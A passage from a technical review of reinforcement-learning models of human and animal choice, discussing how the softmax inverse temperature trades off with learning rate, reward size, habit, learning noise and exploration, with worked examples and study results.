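The memory model turns the latest payoff directly into an option's value, in a way that depends on the state of its memory, rather than building the value up in small steps. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports a similar result for a human task of the same design. There, the latest payoff overwrote the value of the chosen option, while the values of the others drifted towards the recent average reward. Daw and colleagues' fitted learner, which relied almost entirely on the latest payoff, may therefore have described people better than its odd assumptions about drift suggest.

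Some of the structure that the softmax model misses is visible without fitting any model. Suppose one option gave 50 points and then 70, and another gave 90 and then 70. A delta-rule learner is more likely to stay with the second option, because that option's running average is higher. People were more likely to stay with the first, as if they expected the rise to continue.

People also chose in patterns. Their streaks on one option averaged 6.9 trials, compared with 4.5 in simulations of the model with the free update rule. They also chose all four options in four consecutive trials about twice as often as that model did. They may have been checking each option in turn, but softmax assigns low probability to several of these choices, which lowers the fitted β.

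### Staying or leaving

Softmax and its rivals in the previous section all compare the options with one another. Animals looking for food are often thought to do something simpler, which is to stay at a patch until it becomes too poor and then leave. Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026), in *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, turned this idea into a learning model:

P(stay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V − ρ)))

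The delta rule updates V, the value of the current option, and ρ is a fixed threshold. After a switch, the learner forgets the old option and V starts again at ρ. With more than two options, the learner picks the next one at random.

Suppose two decks of cards win on 90% and 80% of draws. Softmax with β = 5 predicts that a subject will choose the better deck 62% of the time, and it predicts the same for decks that win on 20% and 10% of draws. Under the threshold rule with β = 5 and ρ = 0.4, a subject stays with the 90% deck 92% of the time but with the 20% deck 27% of the time.

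In Zid and colleagues' main experiment, 258 online participants each drew 300 times from two decks whose chances of winning drifted. They switched less when both decks were good than when both were poor, as the threshold rule predicts. In a regression on the decks' true chances of winning, only three participants clearly compared the two decks.

That count probably understates how many people compared the decks. Participants could not see how the other deck was changing, and even the current deck's value clearly affected choices in fewer than half of them. Replacing the true chances with an ideal learner's estimates did not change the result, but 300 choices per person may be too few to detect a weak effect of comparing the decks.

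The model fits exclude four people who never switched, leaving 254 people and 76,200 choices. The table reports the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score similar to the BIC; lower is better for both. The last column converts the log-likelihoods into the typical probability the model gave to the choice a person made, which would be 0.5 for a coin toss.

| Model | Parameters per person | AIC | Probability per choice |
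|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 2 | 49,840 | 0.726 |
| Softmax with fading of unchosen values | 3 | 47,887 | 0.738 |
| Threshold rule | 3 | 47,675 | 0.739 |
| Softmax with a two-parameter choice history | 4 | 47,351 | 0.743 |

The threshold rule beats plain softmax by 2,165 AIC points, which is overwhelming evidence in a sample this large. But the likelihood per choice rises only from 0.726 to 0.739 (the total log-likelihoods are −24,413 for softmax and −23,075 for the threshold rule).

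Most of that gain seems to come from repeated choices. People switched on 20.0% of trials, simulated threshold learners on 20.3% and simulated softmax learners on 22.7%. Threshold learners also never switched in 0.7% of simulated sessions, compared with 0.016% for softmax learners.

Softmax with a choice kernel also repeats choices more, and it fit better than the simple threshold model. Adding a similar history term to the threshold model, as Zid and colleagues then did, made that model fit better still. But its average advantage over the matching softmax model was only 0.9 AIC points per person, down from 8.5 without the history terms.

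Letting unchosen values fade closes about nine tenths of the original gap. This makes sense because once the other deck's value has faded to a fixed level, comparing the two decks is nearly the same as comparing the current deck with a threshold. The two accounts are therefore similar, and these fits are only weak grounds for choosing between them.

The threshold model fitted better at the group level in all four further experiments, including one in which the two decks' chances always added up to 1. A version with three options tested the rules more directly. Someone who compares values should usually switch to the better of the two remaining options, but at most 18 of the 270 participants reliably did so. More of them favoured the worse one, which the threshold rule does not predict either, since under that rule people choose between the remaining options at random. Zid and colleagues suggest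 that people may return to options they have not tried recently, which tend to be poor ones.

### Memory and habit in place of value

Collins questions whether people learn values in small steps at all. The reanalysis covers seven datasets in which 594 people learned which of three keys went with each picture, with two to six pictures in a block. People can hold only a few items in working memory, so any slower learning should be easier to see with larger sets of pictures.

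Each picture had two wrong keys. A person who learns from prediction errors should avoid a wrong key they have already tried, so their later mistakes should mostly be on the other one. People did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, their mistakes no longer depended on which wrong key had failed before in four of the five datasets that included that many. In two datasets, late mistakes tended to repeat earlier ones.

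Collins found that models combining working memory with ordinary value learning could not reproduce this pattern. The best model combined working memory with a habit process that strengthens the link between a picture and a key after every press, whether right or wrong. This is a choice kernel with a separate trace for each picture.

The habit process learns nothing useful alone, because it only repeats what the person already does. But working memory steers the person towards the right keys early on, and habit then makes those presses more likely. In Collins's simulations of a two-option bandit task, the habit process developed preferences much like those of a value learner. A softmax model fitted to such choices would attribute the habit to value, and β would partly measure how strongly people follow their own past choices.

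The evidence is strongest for the picture task, where the right answers never changed within a block. Only one dataset, with 34 people, used unreliable feedback, but it supported the same conclusion. A model that combined working memory, habit and value learning also reproduced the pattern of mistakes, but its fit was worse after the penalty for its extra parameters. Value learning may therefore still play a small part, or a larger one in other tasks.

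### Small networks in animals

Animals often complete thousands of trials each, so researchers can fit a network to one individual without having to account for differences between subjects. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, did this for monkeys, rats and mice in reversal tasks and in tasks where a choice led to reward through an intermediate step. Their networks had one to four units, compared with dozens in a typical network.

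These tiny networks outperformed more than 30 established models at predicting choices in all five animal datasets, although some gains were modest. In the reversal task, the two monkeys provided 15,500 trials and ten mice provided 67,009. The approach also worked in three human tasks, where the researchers first trained a large network on everybody's data and then used it to teach a small network for each person.

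Small networks are easier to inspect. In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's reversal data, the learning rate and the tendency to repeat unrewarded choices both changed with the strength of the animal's current preference. After an unrewarded choice, the value of that option drifted towards the value of the other option, rather than towards zero as in standard models of forgetting. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to an ordinary learning model, it predicted choices nearly as well as the network did, so this small change to the value rule accounted for most of what had looked like extra noise.

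Ji-An and colleagues fitted networks to simulated learners whose rules they knew, and the networks did as well as the true model but no better. This suggests that the networks' advantage with real animals reflects structure in the animals' behaviour. Larger networks did no better than the tiny ones on the animal data, which suggests that much of the remaining variation is either random or too subtle to learn from the available trials.

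More training data can improve a network's predictions. When trained on one subject's data alone, the tiny networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials to predict choices better than the standard models. In Eckstein and colleagues' human data, the network's lead grew with the size of the training set. The randomness a network leaves unexplained is therefore an upper limit on how random the choices are.

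Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024) apply the same reasoning to individuals in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*. If a network predicts someone's choices much better than the learning model does, the learning model is probably wrong for that person. If both predict poorly, the person's choices may be noisy, or may follow a pattern the network has not learned. Experiments that repeat the same decision can measure random variability without relying on a network to find every pattern.

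## Can the inverse temperature be separated from the learning rate and the size of rewards?

Fitting can give a misleading β even when a subject learns by the delta rule and chooses by softmax, with no habits or other hidden patterns. The size of the rewards and β have exactly the same effect on choices, so no amount of choice data can separate them. The learning rate and β have similar effects, and researchers can separate them only in some tasks. There are several ways to make the estimates more stable, but each has a drawback, and none of them prevents a misleading β if the model of learning is wrong.

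### Reward size

If every reward and every starting value is multiplied by a constant k, the first prediction error changes from r − Q to kr − kQ. The error is k times its old size, so the updated value is too. The same holds on every later trial. Dividing β by k then leaves βQ unchanged for every option, so every choice probability stays the same.

A model that has both β and a "reward sensitivity" ρ, which multiplies rewards before learning, has one parameter too many. If starting values are zero, choices depend only on the product βρ, so β = 3 with ρ = 2 fits any dataset exactly as well as β = 1 with ρ = 6. Fixing the starting values at another number may make the fit favour one pair, but only because of that assumption. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, avoid the problem by keeping only β. They multiply the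 rewards by it during learning and put the resulting values straight into the softmax formula.

Researchers studying motivation can't tell from the fitted β alone whether a drug halved how much people care about the prizes or doubled the spread of their choice noise, because either change halves β.

It is easier to estimate how much people care about one kind of outcome relative to another. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, used a task in which every choice brought both a win and a loss. They tried a model with one β for wins and another for losses. The two can be estimated separately from choices because changing only one shifts the balance between wins and losses. A model with a single β fitted their data better.

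Comparing β across tasks also requires a common unit. Daw and colleagues' average β was 0.112 per point, in a task that awarded up to 100 points. Pulcu and Browning report an average recovered β of 18, with amounts in pounds. Their formula applies β to one option's expected win minus its expected loss. The other option's win and loss were always £1 minus these amounts, so the difference between the two options is twice as large, and the equivalent β is 9 per pound, or 0.09 per penny. After this conversion the two estimates are close, although the original figures differed by a factor of 160. The comparison assumes that a point in one task is comparable to a penny in the other.

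### Learning rate

Under the delta rule, the latest reward from an option has weight α in its value, and each further choice of the option multiplies that weight by 1 − α. After n further choices, a reward of 1 therefore contributes

βα(1 − α)^n

to the current log odds of choosing the option. *The relation between reinforcement learning parameters and the influence of reinforcement history* (2015) examines this link between learning models and regressions on past rewards and choices. The starting value fades in the same way, with a weight of β(1 − α)^N after N choices.

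A subject with α = 0.1 and β = 10 and another with α = 0.2 and β = 5 both give the latest reward a weight of 1.0. After five further choices, that weight falls to 0.59 for the first subject and 0.33 for the second. The two behave almost identically early in learning, but the weights add up to β over a long history, so the first subject eventually responds twice as strongly to a lasting difference in payoffs.

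The table shows how often each subject would choose option A over an option B that still has a value of zero.

| Experience with A so far | α = 0.1, β = 10 | α = 0.2, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One win | 73% | 73% |
| Three wins | 94% | 92% |
| Ten wins | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Ten wins, then five losses | 98% | 81% |

In a short task, the researcher sees only the first few rows. In a deterministic task, where the right choice always wins, both subjects soon choose correctly almost every time, and more trials add little information. The difference becomes obvious only when A starts losing, because the second subject forgets the earlier wins faster. This is why reversal tasks and drifting payoffs are useful.

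Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues (2022) used a deterministic task in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*. They showed 60 people twelve computer-generated figures, one at a time. Pressing a button won 2 cents for six of the figures and lost 2 cents for the others, and the feedback was always accurate. Participants seemed to perform better in blocks without feedback. The researchers wanted to know whether people's choices followed the learned values more closely in these blocks, which would appear as a higher β.

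The learning rate (α) was fixed at 0.06 for everyone because the task could not separate it from the inverse temperature (β). The best-fitting model let only the general tendency to press change between blocks, and the worst-fitting model let only β change. The first model also fitted better than the second at each of six learning rates between 0.01 and 0.20.

Fixing α works for this purpose because any error in it affects β in both kinds of block. It works less well for comparing people, because a fast learner can look like someone whose choices are less noisy. For example, if someone's true parameters are α = 0.12 and β = 3, a model with α fixed at 0.06 needs a β of about 6 to match their first few choices.

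Kurtenbach and colleagues tested parameter recovery and found correlations above 0.99 between the true and recovered parameters. But they fitted the simulated choices with the same learning rate, α, that had produced them. The test therefore shows that their method can recover the inverse temperature, β, when α is known, but not whether it can do so when people differ in α.

### How well fitting recovers known values

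Pulcu and Browning could estimate the learning rate, α, rather than fix it. Their 70 participants chose between two shapes in six blocks of 60 trials and saw the outcomes of both shapes after every choice. In volatile blocks, the average win or loss shifted every 9 to 15 trials. In noisy blocks, individual wins or losses varied around the average with a standard deviation of 35 pence instead of 5.

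The researchers simulated single blocks with learning rates (α) from 0.01 to 0.99 and inverse temperatures (β) from 1 to 36. Fitting recovered the parameters well except when β was very low. This is expected because at β = 0 the values have no effect on choices, so any learning rate fits equally well. Katahira, Oba and Toyama (2024), in *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?*, found the same pattern in simulated reversal tasks, where estimates of α became less precise as β fell. So when the fitted β is low, the α estimated with it may be imprecise.

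In the real data, fitted β was lower when wins or losses were noisier (p < 0.001 for both), but volatility did not affect it. People may have chosen more randomly when outcomes were noisier, or the fitted model may have exaggerated how much their values changed. With α = 0.3, random variation in outcomes moves the model's values by about 2 pence in the quieter blocks and up to about 15 pence in the noisy ones. If people respond less than proportionally to extreme outcomes, fitted β has to fall to compensate for the model's larger changes in value.

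Parameter recovery varies a good deal between models and tasks. Correlations between true and recovered parameters ranged from 0.70 to 0.89 in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* and from 0.75 to 0.98 in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, even though the model in the second paper included a habit term. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* also found good recovery for most parameters. The exception was reward sensitivity in one task, where the correlation was about 0.46, so only about a fifth of the variation in the estimates reflected true differences.

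The learning rate (α) and inverse temperature (β) can still trade off when parameter recovery looks acceptable. In *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences*, all the recovery correlations for the main model were above 0.55, but the recovered β correlated at −0.24 with the learning rate for positive prediction errors. The paper describes this as a possible sign of a weak trade-off.

A recovery correlation also depends on how widely the simulated subjects differ. *Learning environment-specific learning rates* describes a test that used simulated groups with an average β of 2, 4, 6 or 8. Within each group, β had a standard deviation of 2, matching the real participants, but the researchers calculated the correlation across all the groups together, which raises the standard deviation to 3. If the fitting error also had a standard deviation of 2, the correlation would be 0.71 within a group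 but 0.83 in the pooled data. The estimates would be no more accurate, so the pooled correlation would overstate how well they distinguish people within one real group.

### Longer tasks and priors

More trials help separate the parameters if the later ones contain new information. In *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, Nunes and Rudiuk (2018) simulated bandit tasks with 20, 100 or 200 trials, and fitting errors shrank as the number of trials grew. But real subjects get tired or bored, and their parameters may change during a long session. Researchers can also get more information from each trial by recording response times.

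Researchers can also use a prior, a distribution that represents how plausible each parameter value is before they see the subject's choices. The program then finds the parameters with the highest sum of log-likelihood and log prior. The crudest priors are hard limits, such as requiring α to be between 0 and 1. Nunes and Rudiuk compared hard limits with smooth priors, which make extreme values gradually less plausible. With hard limits, many estimates of α were exactly 0 or 1, although every true value was between 0.2 and 0.8. Subjects whose estimates are at the same limit can't be ranked. Smooth priors mostly kept these subjects in order and made the estimates slightly more accurate overall.

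That comparison favoured smooth priors because the true values of β were all plausible under the prior. Nunes and Rudiuk acknowledge that a badly chosen prior can make estimates worse.

In the four-choice example from the first section, the best-fitting β was infinite when α = 1. Adding the smooth prior that Nunes and Rudiuk used for β brings the estimate down to about 4.1. The prior alone peaks at 4, so the four choices have barely affected this estimate, even though it looks reasonable. With several hundred informative choices, the data would matter much more than the prior.

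Gershman (2016), in *Empirical priors for reinforcement learning models*, proposed basing the prior on parameters fitted to people in an earlier, fairly large dataset. These priors gave more reliable estimates and better predictions than flat priors. Spektor and Kellen (2018) examined the proposal in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*. A model is "sloppy" when quite different parameter values predict almost the same choices.

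In such a model, a prior can make an estimate stable without making it correct. Suppose the data show that the latest reward has a weight (αβ) of 1.0 but contain almost no information about how fast that weight decays. A prior centred on α = 0.2 then gives a β of about 5, even if the subject's true values are α = 0.1 and β = 10. Repeating the experiment would give the same wrong answer. The estimate can be wrong even if the prior improves predictions, because both pairs of values predict similar choices in that task.

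### What hierarchical fitting does to individuals

Hierarchical fitting estimates the prior from the group under study, which avoids borrowing one from different people or a different task. It also pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, an effect known as shrinkage. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the result is

estimate = w × (person's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (group average)

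where w is the variance of true values between people, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the person's fitting error.

Katahira and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the true values have a standard deviation of 1. The fitting error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for some people and 2 for others, so w is 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. Suppose the group average is 5 and two people, one with each level of error, both have an estimate of 7 from their own data. Shrinkage gives 6.6 for the person with the smaller error and 5.4 for the other.

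Shrinking estimates toward the group average is sensible if the aim is to reduce the average error, since an extreme estimate from poor data is probably wrong. But it hides unusual people whose data are poor. For example, someone with a very low inverse temperature (β) will usually get a learning rate (α) close to the group average, because their choices contain little information about α. Shrinkage leaves the ranking of people unchanged if their estimates are equally precise, because it moves them all by the same proportion. If precision differs, shrinkage can change the ranking, and correlations depend more on the people with precise data. These differences in shrinkage can also raise the agreement between repeated sessions.

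If a hierarchical model uses a single group distribution for patients and healthy participants, it pulls the patients' estimates towards those of the healthy participants, which can hide a real difference. Separate distributions avoid this, but they pull the estimates within each group together, so an ordinary statistical test on those estimates will overstate how certain the group difference is. Estimating the group difference inside the hierarchical model is safer because it takes the uncertainty about each person into account.

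### Easier searches

Reverdy and Leonard's guarantee of a single peak does not cover learning tasks, but Zhu and colleagues restore it by relaxing the model. The weights on past rewards no longer have to fall by the same proportion at each step; they only have to be positive and never rise as the rewards get older. Finding the best weights is then a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck at a local peak. In this model the values of unchosen options fade too, so steps are counted in trials rather than in choices of an option.

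The relaxed fit gives option values and choice probabilities, but not α or β. A second step finds the α and β whose weights come closest to the fitted weights. This step is not convex, so it still has to be run from several starting points.

The method's main advantage is speed. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 simulated sessions for each model and task. For the simplest model with two options, the method took about 0.1 seconds per session, compared with 0.4 seconds for an ordinary search and 1.4 seconds for a Bayesian method that samples many plausible parameter values. The Bayesian method was slightly more accurate.

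An even faster version uses only the last five trials. It worked nearly as well in the simulations, but it ignores many of the older rewards that distinguish slow learners from fast ones. The last five trials carry 67% of the total weight when α = 0.2 but only 41% when α = 0.1. Only a tenth of the simulated subjects for the simplest model had learning rates below 0.1, so the simulations may understate the problem for slow learners.

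A convex method finds the best fit more reliably, but it cannot supply information missing from the data. If many pairs of α and β predict the same choices, the likelihood has a long, nearly flat ridge, and its exact maximum is weak evidence of their true values. In Zhu and colleagues' most complex simulations, which had ten options, their method estimated the parameters less accurately than the others did but predicted choice probabilities about as accurately. They concluded that several sets of parameters could probably produce the same behaviour.

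### When the learning rule is wrong

All these remedies assume that the model of learning is right. If it is wrong, the fitted values differ from the subject's own, and the estimate of β shifts to make up for some of the difference. This happens when the model omits a habit or is wrong about the learning rate or the starting values.

Many people seem to learn at different rates from different outcomes. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, for example, reports different learning rates for outcomes that confirm a choice and outcomes that contradict it. Suppose a subject has a learning rate of 0.3 after wins and 0.1 after losses. For a machine that wins with probability p, the subject's average value settles at

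0.3p / (0.3p + 0.1(1 − p))

which is higher than p. A model with a single learning rate expects the average to settle at p itself. The table shows what happens to β when the subject's true β is 4.

| Chances of winning | Subject's average values | Choice of the better machine | β implied by one learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 0.96 and 0.88 | 59% | 1.8 |
| 30% and 10% | 0.56 and 0.25 | 78% | 6.3 |

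The same person looks very noisy when both machines are good and quite consistent when both are poor. These figures use average values, and in a real fit some of the error would appear in the estimate of α instead. Still, two groups that differ only in how they learn from losses could appear to differ in β.

A learning rate that changes over time causes a similar problem. *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown* describes simulated subjects who learned faster after surprising errors. Fitting a model with a constant learning rate to their choices gave an α that was too high and a β that was too low, so flexible learning looked like random choice.

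Wrong starting values matter most in the first few trials. Suppose a subject with α = 0.3 and β = 5 expects 0.5 from both machines, but the researcher's model starts at zero. After one win on A, the subject's values differ by 0.15 and the model's by 0.30, so the model predicts the correct choice probabilities with a β of only 2.5. After one loss on A, the subject prefers B, but both of the model's values are still zero, so it gives each machine a 50% chance whatever β is.

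This error fades as the subject chooses an option more often. After ten choices, about 3% of it is left if α = 0.3, but 35% if α = 0.1. It does not fade for options the subject never tries, unless the model lets the values of unchosen options decay.

Researchers can estimate the starting value instead of assuming it. Kurtenbach and colleagues did this and found positive starting values for 50 of their 60 participants, who tended to press the button before they had learned anything. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* uses a model with a free starting value and separate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors. The extra parameters make the model more realistic, but they also add more ways for changes in other parameters to offset a change in β.

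An ordinary recovery test cannot detect any of these errors. A better check is to simulate subjects with a more complex learning model and fit the simpler model to their choices, as *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown* does. The resulting shift in β shows how large a difference in β between real groups could come from learning alone.

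## Is the variability exploration, imprecise learning or noise at the moment of choice?

A fitted β can be low because the researcher has the wrong model of learning or because the subject's behaviour really does vary. The first section described two sources of such variability, exploration and slips at the moment of choice (choice noise). Subjects may also learn imprecisely, so their values differ from those the delta rule would give (learning noise). All three make a subject pick the lower-valued option more often, and softmax has only β to account for them.

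Changes to the task should affect the three differently. Exploration should increase when information is worth more, for instance when a subject has many choices left in which to use it. Learning noise should have lasting effects, because a distorted value stays in memory until later outcomes correct it. A slip caused by choice noise should not make a slip on the next trial more likely.

Suppose machine A always pays 60 points and machine B always pays 50. A subject who always picks the higher-valued machine values A correctly but mistakenly values B at 70. With α = 0.3, picking B once lowers its value to 64 and picking it again lowers it to 59.8, so the subject returns to A. One learning error has caused two wrong choices in a row. If the subject instead had accurate values but chose the wrong machine at random on 10% of trials, a second wrong choice would follow the first only 10% of the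 time.

### The Horizon Task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) designed the Horizon Task to test whether people explore more when information is worth more. Participants play many short games, each with two new slot machines. Each machine's average payoff stays fixed during a game, and individual payoffs vary around it with a standard deviation of 8 points. All payoffs so far remain on the screen. The computer dictates the first four picks, which are split two and two between the machines in "equal" games and one and three in "unequal" games. The participant then makes either one or six free choices, and knows from the start how many.

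The analysis uses only the first free choice. At that point participants have the same kind of information whether they have one choice left or six, and the forced picks have broken the usual link between how good an option is and how well the participant knows it. When only one choice is left, participants can't use anything they learn from it. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, which uses the same task, therefore treats the one-choice games as a baseline for how much each person likes or dislikes unfamiliar options and how variable their choices are.

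The model is a softmax rule with an information bonus:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ΔR + φΔI + b)))

ΔR is the difference between the average payoffs from A and B so far. ΔI is 1 if A is the machine played once, −1 if B is, and 0 in equal games. The bonus φ is in points, and b is a preference for A's side of the screen. Wilson and colleagues fitted β and φ separately for games with one free choice and games with six.

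Both kinds of exploration increased with the number of free choices, called the horizon. Of the 30 students in the analysis, 25 had a larger information bonus when they had six choices left, and 28 had a lower β. With six choices left, participants picked the less familiar machine half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower. Choices also became more variable in the equal games, where both machines were equally familiar.

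This is the best-known evidence that some randomness is purposeful. A general lack of interest in the points or a constant rate of inattention would lower β in both kinds of game. Thompson sampling, one ingredient of Gershman's hybrid model, does not explain the result either, because its randomness depends on the subject's uncertainty, which is the same at the first free choice whatever the horizon.

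But a longer horizon could also make choices more variable for reasons other than purposeful exploration. A mistake on the first of six choices loses a smaller share of the game's total than a mistake on an only choice, so participants may take less care. The best first choice is also harder to work out when five more follow. Variability falls again during the longer games. People may be exploring less because they have less time left to use what they learn, but by then they have also seen more payoffs and know better which machine pays more.

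An ideal player of this task would add a bonus of the right size to the estimated value of the less familiar machine and always choose the higher total, with no randomness. Participants' bonuses seemed to be larger than ideal, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that random exploration may partly compensate for this error. In a spatial version of the task built to compare rats with people, a longer horizon did not make choices more random, so the effect of horizon on randomness may depend on how the choice is presented.

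Animals can also make their choices more variable when variability is rewarded. In *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task*, Belkaid, Bousseyrol and colleagues (2020) rewarded mice for sequences of choices that did not repeat. The mice gradually became more variable, although learning a fixed sequence would have brought them more rewards. They did not become more variable when every choice had the same probability of reward. The mice were not gathering information about unknown payoffs, so this is evidence that animals can adjust their variability, but only indirect evidence that they use it to explore.

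### Errors that build up with each piece of evidence

A bandit task usually gives the subject one outcome per choice, which makes it hard to tell an error in processing the outcome from an error in choosing. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* by varying the amount of evidence behind each choice. Participants watched a rapid sequence of 2 to 16 tilted patterns, called cards, and then judged which of two or three decks the cards came from. Each deck favoured a different tilt, but their tilts overlapped so much that a single card was weak evidence.

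Errors could enter at three stages. Participants might first misperceive the tilt of a card, then misjudge what it implied about the decks or add it wrongly to the running total, and finally choose the wrong deck even with the right total. Drugowitsch and colleagues call errors at the second stage imperfections of inference. If each card adds an independent error, the variance of the total after 16 cards is eight times the variance after 2. The size of an error made only when choosing doesn't depend on the number of cards.

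Variability rose almost in proportion to the number of cards, which rules out errors at the moment of choice as the main source. Misperception would also build up with each card, but it could explain the results alone only if participants had a discrimination threshold of about 20 degrees. The threshold measured in a second experiment, which included trials where participants judged only the last card, was 2.4 degrees.

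In a model that included misperception, inference errors and errors of choice, inference errors accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second. In the first experiment, inference errors alone would have made about 13% of choices suboptimal, compared with 2% for misperception and 3% for errors of choice.

Errors of inference can still be systematic. The review *Noise in Cognition* points out that deterministic calculations that fall short of the ideal might produce the same inefficiency. In a third experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues therefore showed each sequence twice, at different times and without telling participants, to separate systematic biases, which lead to the same choice both times, from random errors, which often don't. About a third of the variability was systematic. For example, participants gave too much weight to recent cards and to cards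 close to vertical or horizontal. The other two thirds was unrelated to any stable bias.

These participants were weighing evidence about a known set of decks, and both answers offered equal information, so there was nothing to explore. The experiment therefore cannot determine how much of the variability in a bandit task is exploration, but it does show that people can make many errors before the moment of choice, whereas softmax assumes that all errors occur at that moment.

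### A noisy delta rule

Findling and colleagues (2019), a group that included Wyart, applied this idea to learning from reward. They added a random error to every update of the delta rule:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q) + ε

The error ε comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of ζ|r − Q|, so it tends to be larger after a larger prediction error. The parameter ζ sets how imprecise the learner is. The scaling follows Weber's law, the finding in perception research that people's errors in judging a quantity grow in proportion to its size. The next update starts from the noisy value, so the error persists.

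The table shows what this noise does to a learner with α = 0.3 and ζ = 0.5 who makes no errors when choosing. The learner values A at 50 and B at 52, and then plays A. The last column gives the β required to explain the errors using a model with an exact delta rule.

| Payoff from A | Value of A without noise | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that noise reverses the order of A and B | β implied by exact learning |
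|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 50.6 | 1 | 8% | 1.7 per point |
| 70 | 56 | 10 | 34% | 0.16 per point |

After the surprising payoff, the same learner seems about ten times noisier. Tasks whose payoffs keep changing produce many such surprises, so an ordinary softmax fit would give a low β even if the subject never chose at random.

Fitting this model is harder than fitting an ordinary softmax model. Under the exact delta rule, α and the past rewards determine every value, but with noisy updates the same rewards can lead to many different values, none of which the researcher can see. Findling and colleagues used a Monte Carlo method, which essentially simulates many copies of the learner, each with its own random errors. Averaging over the copies gives the predicted probability of the next choice. Copies that gave a high probability to the choice the person made then get more weight in later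 predictions.

The full model also puts the noisy values through a softmax, so it can attribute variability to learning, to choice or to both. It can separate the two sources because learning noise produces runs of related errors, mostly after surprises. In simulations, the fits recovered both ζ and β well when the researchers varied one and held the other at the group's average.

Findling and colleagues compared versions of this model on 59 people from two experiments with changing payoffs. Participants saw only the outcome of the option they chose in one condition, and both outcomes in another. When they saw only the chosen option's outcome, the best model included both learning noise and softmax. The Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another, was about 10^50 in favour of including learning noise and about 10^82 in favour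 of including softmax. Overall, learning noise accounted for most non-greedy choices, in which participants chose the option that an exact learner would have valued less.

In the other condition, participants learn about both options whichever they pick, which removes the main reason to explore. A model with learning noise and a greedy choice rule fitted this condition better than one with learning noise and softmax, by a Bayes factor of about 10^16. If participants often chose the wrong option by accident, softmax should have improved the fit here too. The choice noise in the first condition therefore looks more like exploration than error.

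Findling and colleagues also found two physical measurements that predicted how much each learning step varied and how that variation affected choices. One was the response to rewards in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that researchers associate with adjusting behaviour. The other was the brief widening of the pupil. Pupil size partly reflects activity in the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline, so the team suggested that this system might affect how much learning varies.

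These measurements make it more likely that the noise term reflects something in the learner, though not necessarily something random. The learning-noise term can also include the effects of any orderly process that the delta rule leaves out, if those effects last from trial to trial. With their network, Eckstein and colleagues found several such processes in a similar task, including a sensitivity to reward that rose and fell within a session. A learner who deliberately updates more after some surprises than after others would also have variable learning steps, and might well show a wider pupil and a stronger brain response at the same moments.

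### How people adjust both kinds of noise

Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023), in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, estimated learning noise and choice noise together by fitting a Kalman filter with noisy updates and a softmax. Their task had three conditions. In the reference condition, each option's average payoff was fixed and single payoffs varied moderately. Single payoffs varied more in the stochastic condition, and the averages changed in the volatile condition. They analysed data from 154 people, and from another 142 in a replication. Fitting the data again required both kinds of noise in every condition.

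In the volatile condition, people chose more variably (lower β) but learned more precisely (lower learning noise) than in either of the other conditions, and both changes appeared again in the replication. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that this combination suits an environment that keeps changing. In the original group, people whose learning noise fell most were not especially likely to show a large drop in β, so the two changes seem to be independent.

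This fits poorly with the idea that learning noise makes people so variable when payoffs change, but it does not quite contradict it, because the fitted parameter measures noise relative to the size of the prediction error. If prediction errors are larger in a volatile environment, total learning noise can stay the same or grow while the parameter falls.

In the same data, people with noisier choices switched between options far more often (rank correlation 0.71), whereas people with noisier learning switched slightly less often (−0.14), although they too were less accurate. Someone who has stored a wrong value tends to stay with the wrong option. Counting switches, which some studies use as a simple measure of exploration, would therefore miss most of the learning noise.

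### Facing the same choice twice

Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, applied the method of repeated problems to the Horizon Task. Each game appeared twice, several minutes apart, with the same forced picks and the same payoffs from those picks, but participants did not know this. The main analysis covers 65 students, who played an average of about 65 pairs each.

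Suppose machine A pays 40 and then 60, while machine B pays 55 and then 50. B has the higher average, 52.5 against 50. A participant who gives 70% of the weight to the latest payoff values A at 54 and B at 51.5, so picks A on both occasions. A model based on plain averages treats both choices as noise, although the participant followed a rule each time.

Researchers can use the repeated games to detect such rules without guessing what they are. If a participant picks the machine with the lower average 20% of the time, completely at random, the two choices in a pair should differ in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs. If the payoffs on the screen fully determine the choice, none should differ. Wang and Wilson did this calculation separately for each difference in average payoff, and the share of pairs that differed fell between the two predictions at both horizons.

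One study split the noise in the softmax model into a part that is identical in both versions of a game and a part drawn anew each time. The repeatable part made up 14% of the variance (95% interval 5% to 29%), and the newly drawn part made up the other 86%.

The repeatable part's 14% share of the variance is probably an underestimate. In simulations, the fits underestimated its standard deviation by about a third. A rough correction would raise its share to about 26%, close to the one-third share that Drugowitsch and colleagues found in their card task.

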